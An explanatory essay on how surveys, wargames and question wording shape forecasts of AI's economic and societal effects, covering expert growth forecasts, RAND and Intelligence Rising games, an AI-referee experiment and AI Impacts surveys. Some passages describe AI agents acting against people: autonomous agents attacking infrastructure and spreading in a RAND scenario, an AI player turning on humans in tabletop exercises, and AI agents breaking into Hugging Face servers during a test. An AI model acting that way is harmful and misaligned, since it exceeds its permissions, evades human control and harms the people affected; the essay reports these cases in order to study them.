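National productivity figures show no clear break either. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital cannot explain, averaged about 1 per cent a year in the United States over the five years to 2025. The spread of information technology in the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to this growth, which gives economists a rough benchmark for an ordinary technology boom.

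The data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change, but they do little to refute *AI 2027*, which does not depend on an economy-wide boom by early 2026. The behaviour of AI companies is a better test of that scenario, and adoption there looks much faster, even if Anthropic's engineers are overestimating when they report a fourfold gain in productivity.

### How similar forecasts can hide large disagreements

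Suppose two experts both expect the economy to grow by 2 per cent a year without rapid AI progress. Expert A gives rapid progress a 50 per cent chance and expects 4 per cent growth if it happens, so A's overall forecast is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0 per cent. Expert B gives rapid progress only a 20 per cent chance but expects 10 per cent growth if it happens, so B's overall forecast is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent.

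The forecasts differ by only 0.6 points. To find out where the gap comes from, one can change one belief at a time and set the other to the average of the two experts:

- **Pace of progress:** B's probability is 30 points lower than A's. A thinks rapid progress would add 2 points of growth and B thinks it would add 8, an average of 5. The difference in probability therefore contributes −0.3 × 5 = −1.5 points.
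- **Effects of progress:** B expects rapid progress to add 6 points more than A does. Their average probability is 35 per cent, so this difference contributes 6 × 0.35 = +2.1 points.

The two differences almost cancel out, so the forecasts are only 0.6 points apart. If rapid progress became certain, the gap would grow to 6 points. To detect this, a survey has to ask for the probability of each scenario and a forecast under each one.

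### What five groups forecast

Karger and colleagues asked for both. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work for AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took participants eight hours on average, and the organisers paid the experts $100 an hour.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted finished the survey, and the team later removed 26 who did not meet its criteria. Just two of the remaining economists came from the sample of very well-known ones, such as Nobel laureates. About a third of the economists worked in North America, although every question was about the United States. Giving more weight to under-represented economists made little difference to the results.

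Participants read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student, and it can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
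- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

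On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 per cent chance, moderate progress 47.4 per cent and rapid progress 14.0 per cent. They therefore gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61.4 per cent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6 per cent, and the public gave it 18.1 per cent.

The table shows each group's median forecasts, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. It combines the AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts", as the study mostly does. Growth is the yearly average for the five years up to the date shown. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

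| Group | Growth by 2030: overall / rapid | Growth by 2050: overall / rapid | Participation in 2030: overall / rapid | Participation in 2050: overall / rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61% / 60% | 60% / 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62% / 61% | 60% / 58% |

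The economists' best-known forecasts for 2050, growth of 3.5 per cent and labour force participation of 55 per cent, assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Even on that assumption, they expect slower growth than the American average of about 4 per cent between 1951 and 1973. The higher growth in this scenario would make the economy of 2050 about 25 per cent larger than in their overall forecast. Some economists have discussed growth of 30 per cent a year, but no group's median forecast comes close.

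The fall in participation would still be serious. Participation was 62 per cent in February 2026, and economists expect it to fall to about 59 per cent by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. Rapid progress would lower it by about four more points, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs. Economists expect unemployment to be only 6 per cent if progress is rapid, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

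The medians also don't show how unsure the economists are. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' ranges for 2050 under rapid progress and found roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45 per cent.

Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

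The economists expect slow adoption. They estimate that generative AI assisted with about 3 per cent of American working hours in 2024 and will assist with about 10 per cent in 2030, or 24 per cent if progress is rapid. If an assisted hour remained 25 per cent more productive, the rapid scenario would raise output per hour by about 5 per cent over six years, or just under 0.9 points a year. The economists' own forecast is slightly higher, with productivity growth about 1.3 points above its 2025 rate. Anyone who expects much faster growth has to believe that people will use AI for far more of their work or get far more value from each use. Hours of assisted work also exclude the work AI does without a person, which could be the most important part of the rapid scenario.

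Forecasts varied more within the groups than between them. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median AI expert expected growth 1.8 percentage points higher than the median economist did. But the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 3.1 to 10 per cent, a range of almost seven points. Whether someone works in AI is therefore a fairly weak guide to their economic forecast.

Forecasts did not explain the groups' policy preferences well either. The public's forecasts were close to the economists', but 57 per cent of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14 per cent of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72 per cent supported.

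### Measuring disagreement about pace and effects

Karger and colleagues then tried to measure whether experts disagree more about how fast AI will progress or about what it would do. They fitted a probability distribution to each participant's low, middle and high estimates for each main outcome, both overall and under rapid progress. They had no such ranges for slow and moderate progress, so they combined those two scenarios and inferred the distribution from the other answers.

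Imagine picking a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's distribution. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shows how widely the outcomes would spread. The study divides it into four parts:

V[Y] = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Y is the outcome, R records whether progress is rapid, and I is the forecaster. E stands for an average, V for a variance, and the vertical line means "given". From left to right, the terms measure:

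- how unsure each forecaster is about the outcome in a given scenario;
- how much forecasters disagree about the outcome in a given scenario, which the study treats as disagreement about effects;
- how much uncertainty comes from each forecaster not knowing which scenario will happen;
- how much forecasters disagree about the probabilities of the scenarios, which is disagreement about pace.

The table gives the results for the economists, as percentages of the total variance.

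| Outcome | Own uncertainty about the outcome | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7 | 16.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Growth, 2050 | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2 | 11.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2030 | 80.1 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
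| Wealth share of the richest 10%, 2050 | 79.0 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

For every outcome, economists disagree far more about effects than about pace, and so do the other groups. Most of the variance comes from each economist being very unsure about the future even within a single scenario, rather than from disagreement between economists.

However, the contrast between effects and pace partly reflects the mild effects that these economists expect from rapid progress. The pace term equals the variance of the probabilities they give to rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the average extra growth they expect from it. The published shares imply that this extra growth is only about one percentage point. If it were ten points, the same disagreement about probabilities would produce a pace term a hundred times as large.

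Much of the disagreement about effects also has little to do with highly capable AI. Of the 16.1 per cent for growth in 2030, only 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario. The other 10.5 come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may simply disagree about trade, immigration or ageing. For participation in 2050, those two scenarios account for about 32 of the 40 points. Their shares also include disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate, although that concerns pace. This part is probably small, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points.

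The study's method, applied to experts A and B, attributes 45 per cent of the variance to effects and 5 per cent to pace. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty about the scenario. The split between effects and pace is much more lopsided than 2.1 points against 1.5 because the method counts disagreement about the rapid scenario in full whenever that scenario is drawn. In an overall forecast, that disagreement is weighted by the scenario's probability. Since economists give rapid progress only a 14 per cent chance, a rough adjustment reduces the 5.6 per cent for effects to about 0.8 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for pace. Economists still disagree more about the effects of rapid progress than about its likelihood, but by a factor of two or three instead of nearly twenty.

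### Cunningham's case that the disagreement is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion by comparing published forecasts. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists estimates such as 1.5 percentage points of extra annual growth from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters mostly agree about AI's present economic impact, the rate of adoption and how well AI can replace human services, but differ mainly over how capable AI will become.

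Some of the most extreme published estimates support him. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, because he thinks most of the tasks AI can currently affect are of low value or hard to automate reliably. In Anton Korinek's model, productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year, but the model assumes the economy already has AGI. The second figure is more than 250 times the first, but both could be right because they assume different levels of AI capability.

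The survey removes this source of confusion by giving everyone the same description of AI, but their answers still differ widely. This is strong evidence against the claim that economists would agree if they expected the same technology. It is weaker evidence about the wider public debate, because the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the historical data beside the questions may have biased answers towards past growth rates.

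Participants may also have imagined something milder than the scenario they read. In their written explanations, those who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he felt he had really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Once he did, he concluded that the effects would be extreme. If some participants answered without taking the rapid scenario literally, part of their apparent disagreement about economics came from imagining different AI capabilities.

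In a second survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice as much as in the main survey, but the overall forecast for growth by 2030 was still 2.5 per cent. This is unsurprising if economists think rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, because a ten-point increase in its probability would then raise the forecast by only 0.1 points. Under rapid progress, the panel's computer scientists had a median forecast of 5 per cent growth by 2030, compared with the economists' 3 per cent.

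The forecasts in both surveys are only for the United States, which has the leading AI companies. The effects could differ in countries that buy AI from abroad, which might adopt it more slowly or keep less of the profit. The main outcomes are also economic, so two people could agree on growth and jobs even if only one of them expected AI to escape human control.

The descriptions of AI also stop in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050. Two economists might agree that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030, but one might expect it to level off then and the other might expect another twenty years of rapid improvement. The study would count their different forecasts for 2050 as a disagreement about AI's effects, even though the economists disagree about how fast AI will improve. This could be one reason the share of variance attributed to effects rises from 12 per cent for participation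 in 2030 to 40 per cent in 2050.

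## Wargames: how roles, rules and referees shape the result

Players in a wargame have to deal with one another's choices, which people answering a survey don't. Their treaty may fail because another team breaks it, or their lead may vanish because a rival steals their technology. A game can therefore bring out reactions that a lone forecaster would miss. But the designers choose who can act, what each team can do and how a referee decides what works, so a result may reflect the designers' beliefs as much as the players' judgement.

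### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the paper's four authors helped create the game and refereed it, and they are unusually open about how this may have affected the results.

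A turn represents two years and goes roughly as follows:

1. The referee briefs the players on the state of the world, including what AI can already do. A "technology tree" sets out which advances can follow. The designers made progress faster than their own median forecasts, partly to show players that AI might advance sooner than they expected.
2. Players take their roles. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The designers tried other roles early on, but those teams had few useful moves because they neither built nor governed advanced AI.
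3. Teams negotiate and then choose their moves without seeing anyone else's. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research capacity between AI projects. It may keep either choice secret.
4. The referee decides what happens, a step called adjudication. Each team has scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power and for money. The referee combines these with dice rolls and personal judgement.
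5. The referee describes the new state of the world and updates the scores. New AI products bring problems such as disinformation, which lower a "global stability" score if nobody deals with them. Every second turn, dice help to decide an American election.

The time limit also affects the result. The games averaged about four and a half hours, so a four-turn game would give players about an hour for every two years of policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best outcomes depend on trust that governments build over years, but players have little time to build any.

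The designers also define success. Teams have their own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses. If a company can win by building the most advanced AI, its players have a reason to race that may be stronger or weaker than a real company's. At the end, any team that deploys such a system usually has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe, and the designers set the odds.

### RAND's Infinite Potential games

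RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" games, part of its Infinite Potential series, use a much simpler format. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people usually play the president's senior security advisers. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, they hear how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and advise the president again. Notetakers record which questions divided the group and what players wished the government had ready.

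RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players get the same second crisis whatever they recommended in the first turn. This makes runs with different players easy to compare. But the games cannot show whether a recommendation would have worked, because no referee rules on it.

In "Two Moonshots", players first learn that China will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. They then hear that an American company claims to have built it already and wants the government's help. In the six runs that Predd and colleagues summarise, players wanted a way to check such technical claims quickly and a framework for working with AI companies. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data.

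The players' advice depended largely on whether they thought being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected one wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Everyone in a run had the same briefing and answered the same question, so much of this disagreement must have come from what players already believed. Some of it came from how they defined AGI, because players with different definitions also disagreed about how much time was left to act.

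The "Robot Insurgency" games began in spring 2025. In their scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the first turn, players found that their best responses conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if AI agents were responsible, they needed China's help to shut down networks. They also found steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A week after the attack, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out and are spreading around the world.

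Only 17 of the 50 players in those four runs were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the same group. Another group had one official and eleven analysts. So the results are better evidence of what a mixed group of experts would advise than of what a real government would do.

RAND's newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and three co-authors, 16 November 2026), covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In nearly every game, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers very quickly. The report warns that this could overwhelm existing safety nets and concludes that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to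 respond".

This sounds far more alarming than the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which economists expected unemployment of only about 6 per cent even with rapid AI progress. But both could be right, because the economists estimated how large the disruption would be, while RAND's players started with a severe disruption and had to respond to it. The 26 games suggest that governments would struggle if the economists' estimate is far too low, but they give no reason to raise it.

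### What recurred in Intelligence Rising

Most games of Intelligence Rising had 8 to 12 players. The five games held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, had 20 to 60. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant rule beside most of the recurring outcomes. The table shows how some of these rules could have helped produce those outcomes.

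| Recurring outcome | Rule or ruling that makes it more likely |
|---|---|
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI in the final turn | All teams climb the same technology tree, at a pace the designers set |
| Governments react too slowly, and global stability falls | A government has two policy actions every two years, while new AI products keep creating problems |
| The United States is less consistent than China | Dice help to decide an American election every four years; the paper mentions no equivalent for China |
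| China nationalises its AI companies more easily | Referees make the American government pass extra checks |
| Someone breaks an agreement to slow down | The referee may ask each party in secret whether it wants to cheat |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Teams that fall behind can still win by using military or cyber power |

The designers may have been right to include these rules. American presidents face elections, and an American government would probably meet more resistance if it tried to take over a company. But a game with those rules cannot provide independent evidence that elections or nationalisation will matter.

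The broken agreements are also weaker evidence of bad faith than they appear, because when several parties sign an agreement, one may well break it even if each is likely to comply.

The rules explain other results less well. In almost every game, the referee offered the team with the most advanced AI a chance to delay its use. No team ever delayed because of an immediate safety concern, although many players had spent the game warning others about the risks. In some games, players did pause development earlier, and those games often ended better. This suggests that stopping is easier before the finish is near, although players also have nothing real to lose by gambling recklessly in the last few minutes of a game.

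The players' backgrounds also affected the results. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. But most games took place in Europe or the United States, and many players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The portrayal may therefore reflect how Western players imagine China more than how China would behave.

The records are also incomplete. Referees filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest. The three referees regularly exchanged lessons, so when they remember the same patterns, their accounts are not independent.

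### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, which its team used in writing *AI 2027*, begin much closer to superintelligence. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and his character became more capable every round. Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. The referee can make up for this by letting the AI's plans succeed more often, but then has to guess how much cleverer than its player the AI should be.

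In one version, the player draws the AI's goals at random from a range that includes harmful and harmless ones, so the designers' choice of range affects how often the AI turns against people.

Another player has described two versions with opposite outcomes. In one, a competent American government, very worried about AI, led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AI systems won easily. China had little to offer the Americans, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left hardly any time for diplomacy. Two games cannot establish a pattern, but they show how much can depend on the attitudes that designers give a government.

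Other organisations have begun to reuse the format. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how the group Sentient Futures ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged, then rewrote the starting scenario to explore what AGI might mean for animals. If more groups reuse the exercise, their games may produce similar results because they use the same rules.

### How much shared design could explain

The table compares the three series.

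| | Infinite Potential | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 52 by late 2025, and more since | 43 | About 25 before *AI 2027*, and more since |
| Players | Usually 10 to 16 officials, analysts or other leaders | Usually 8 to 12, mostly with an interest in AI | People playing governments, companies, safety researchers and the AI |
| Fixed in advance | Both crises and a list of options | Teams, technology tree, pace and conditions for winning | Starting scenario and fast AI progress |
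| Who decides what works | Nobody; the second turn is already written | The referee, with dice | The referee |
| Recurring outcomes | Players lack information, technical expertise and plans | Races, theft, broken agreements and slow governments | Opposite endings in the two versions described above |

RAND's total has probably grown a great deal, because RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* refers to hundreds of simulations.

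The clearest agreement is between Infinite Potential and Intelligence Rising, where governments were nearly always unprepared. Shared design could explain much of this agreement. Both series put players under time pressure, make AI advance quickly and recruit many people who already take AI risk seriously. RAND's notetakers also look for missing capabilities and plans, so every report is bound to contain some. Shenk and colleagues, for example, list better monitoring of biological threats and stronger intelligence among the capabilities that would help after an AI-designed virus is released.

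But not all of the agreement comes from the game's design. When experienced officials say that the United States has no plan for finding and shutting down compromised robots, they are making a claim about the present that others can check. The claim would be equally good evidence in an interview, although the game may have prompted them to notice the gap.

RAND runs the same scenario with different groups, which shows how much the result depends on the players. To find out how much it depends on the design, separate teams would have to write their own games about the same problem, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend. A useful variation would start with slow AI progress, or let governments make a move each time companies get a new product.

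### An experiment that changed only the referee

Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, calls the referee "the dominant player", because whoever decides which moves succeed controls the world that everyone else sees. This influence is hard to measure in an ordinary game, since every ruling changes what the players do next. Epstein (2026) avoided this problem in *Thumb on the scale* by ruling again on moves from finished games.

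Epstein runs the Long Game Project, a consultancy that sells wargames. It had published an AI-refereed exercise about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, a regulator and outside investigators, followed a fixed script for six turns. Epstein took 378 actions from nine of these games, kept every die roll, and compared four ways of refereeing:

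- Under rigid refereeing, the rulebook decides. A player states the chance that an action will succeed, and a formula turns this into a target for a 20-sided die. The player gets a bonus for having more arguments in favour than against.
- Under semi-rigid refereeing, an AI judge starts with the rulebook's target and may adjust it.
- Under free refereeing, the AI judge chooses the target itself.
- A panel of four AI judges, each ruling freely, uses the median of their answers.

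In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player got a bonus of 2, so any roll of 7 or more would succeed, a 70 per cent chance, and the 10 was enough. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 with no bonus. That lowered the chance to 45 per cent, and the same roll failed.

The table gives the results for all 378 actions. The last column shows how often a judge changed an outcome when Epstein asked it to rule on the same actions again.

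| Referee | Successes | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's | Outcomes that changed on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | – | None |
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 | 258 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 279 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Free, Opus 5 | 280 | 47 | 15.9% |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 251 | 44 | 13.5% |
| Panel of four | 279 | 40 | Not tested |

The panel's rulings produced only eight more successes than the rulebook's, but they changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. An organiser who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of these changes.

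How much freedom a judge had mattered more than which AI did the judging. A free judge contradicted itself on about one action in seven. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Gemini changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than this inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. The judges also gave no useful warning of which rulings were likely to change. No panel member reported being unsure, and outcomes were about as likely to change when the panel agreed closely as when it was divided.

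Epstein then checked whether the changes affected the four findings that the exercise had published. The final column below includes the second runs.

| Published finding | Rulings behind it | Games in which it happened, as published | Range with other referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The laboratory opens a hidden phase of the incident to investigators | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
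| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators admit that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

Changing the referee did not reverse any of the findings, but it made one much stronger. With the panel as referee, the next generation of agents resumed the earlier work in every game instead of in two thirds of them. In each game, that result depended on whether a single action succeeded. Even rerunning the same judge sometimes raised the count and sometimes lowered it.

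Epstein suggests organisers report how many rulings each finding depends on. This is sensible, but the number is only a rough guide. The finding that depended on 11 rulings moved less than the one that depended on 15, so how close each ruling was must also matter.

The experiment used only AI referees, so the percentages may not apply to human referees, who may be more or less consistent. The AI referees also knew less about the game than a human expert would. The experiment cannot show which rulings were correct. Epstein plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's decisions, which would give a first comparison between human and AI rulings.

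The underlying problem also applies to human referees. If one ruling decides a major outcome, any referee who might reasonably have ruled either way could change the finding. Human referees may even have more influence than these AI judges, whose changes largely cancelled out, because a person with a firm idea of how the story should go could favour the same side in every ruling. In a live game, players would also respond to each ruling, so an early one could affect everything that followed.

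Intelligence Rising is therefore more exposed to this problem than Infinite Potential. Its referees have to rule, often quickly, on almost any action a team can invent. A participant in an AI Futures exercise similarly complained that the referee had too little time to respond realistically to creative strategies.

### Rehearsing disasters without predicting them

Wargames are good at uncovering options, misunderstandings and missing plans. In "Robot Insurgency", players realised they did not know which systems the government could shut down, or which infrastructure to disconnect first. One run is enough to discover a gap like this.

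Repeating a game does not show how likely its results are in reality. Suppose that 40 teams could have delayed a dangerous AI system and none did. If they were a random sample of real decisions, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of delay was below about 7 per cent. But the teams played under the same rules, with the same few referees and no real consequences. More games of the same kind would make the estimate look more precise without making it more relevant to real companies.

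In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. In *The Day After 2* (2026), Sean Lawson, a critic of cybersecurity policy, argues that journalists often mistake such scenarios for evidence of the threat. Readers see serious people preparing for a disaster and conclude that it must be likely. Lawson adds that companies can use these exercises much like marketing, to persuade Congress to adopt policies that suit them.

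Lawson traces the pattern to the 1990s, when RAND adapted its "day after" method to cyberattacks. In a 1996 study, RAND imagined devastating Iranian attacks on the United States and its allies. Lawson points out that in the current war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses so far.

One wrong guess does not show that today's fears are exaggerated. AI agents did break into Hugging Face, which is evidence of a threat whether or not anyone had rehearsed it. RAND doesn't sell AI, so Lawson's point about marketing applies less to its games than to those run by AI companies. But his main criticism applies to everyone who runs such games, because managing a vivid simulated crisis may make players think a real one is more likely.

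Smith and colleagues give the best reason to rehearse anyway. They think AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with all of them in advance, so policy will probably develop in response to crises, and officials who have already thought about a crisis will have more options when one happens. Girven likewise says the purpose of RAND's games is "not prediction but preparedness", and Lawson himself agrees that contingency planning is important.

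How much a government should spend on preparing still depends on probabilities. Suppose a plan for shutting down compromised machines costs $10 million a year and would prevent $20 billion of damage in a disaster. The plan is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is more than 0.05 per cent a year, so officials hardly need a forecast. If the government instead prevented the same damage by spending $2 billion a year on replacing vulnerable equipment, the chance would have to be more than 10 per cent a year. A wargame might give officials the idea for either policy, but they would need other evidence to justify the second.

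## How wording, definitions and storytelling change the answers

When a government asks experts for probabilities, the answers depend on how it asks. Some of the clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and often gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Its October 2023 survey included 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Researchers who received one version of a question gave even odds that machines would be able to outperform people at everything by 2047, but the date was 2116 among those who received another version.

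### Every task or every job

The earlier date is for "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The later date is for "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

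Taken literally, the dates are in the wrong order. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Some tasks aren't part of any job, so if the two dates differ, full automation of labour should come first. But researchers put it much later in all three surveys with published dates.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
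| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. One is that only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose a researcher sees a 20 per cent chance that a war or other disaster will end AI research for good. When asked for the year by which the jobs milestone has a 50 per cent chance, this researcher should name the year in which their forecast for an undisrupted world reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 62.5 = 50. That would push the answer back, but probably by less than the 69-year gap.

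The jobs question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a particular, difficult job in mind when they reached the main question, whereas people answering the tasks question may have thought of typical tasks. Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something small, like folding laundry. Someone could imagine AI that does each part of a surgeon's work but cannot put the parts together, although the survey's definition also counts the whole operation as a task.

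Both versions of the questionnaire included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the gap should not reflect slow deployment. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless offer that simpler explanation, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If professional reviewers can overlook the instruction, some respondents probably did too.

The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers at a steady rate gave a third estimate, a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years from the tasks question than to the 93 from the jobs question. The earlier date could still be wrong, because the last part of the distance may be the hardest.

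### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimated the probability for each. On the tasks question, the group estimating years put a 50 per cent chance at 2040, 17 years away, while the group estimating probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away.

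Both groups forecast the same event with the same definition, so this 17-year gap is a framing effect. It is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The gap may be partly because a list of dates reaching 50 years ahead makes a distant date seem reasonable.

The change between surveys is still informative because both surveys used both formats. Even the later of the two answers in 2023 was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Surveys like these are therefore better at showing which way opinion is moving than at giving a date. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025.

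The organisers must also turn many answers into a single date. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The year 2047 is where the average curve crosses 50 per cent, which can be far from the date the middle researcher would give. Suppose five researchers each think a milestone has a constant chance of arriving each year, and their curves reach 50 per cent after 10, 15, 20, 200 and 500 years. The middle researcher's answer is 20 years, but the average curve takes about 32 years to reach 50 per cent because the two sceptics' low probabilities reduce the average. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data, pooling the tasks and jobs questions, and found that the result depends strongly on how one combines the answers.

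Wording also affects what the survey seems to show about takeoff speed. In one question, respondents judged an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In another question, respondents estimated the probability that global technological progress would speed up dramatically after high-level machine intelligence. The median was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. These answers are compatible, since five years is between two and thirty, but a journalist could truthfully report either that researchers give an intelligence explosion about even odds or that they give a rapid one a 20 per cent chance.

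### Very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in 2023, when it asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

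The two groups answered in different forms, and only one saw examples, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more. Either could have a large effect. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1 per cent" because it is the smallest round number, and few people would think of writing 0.0000067 per cent. Seeing examples of rare events may lead people to think extinction belongs among them. It isn't clear that either median reflects what people believed.

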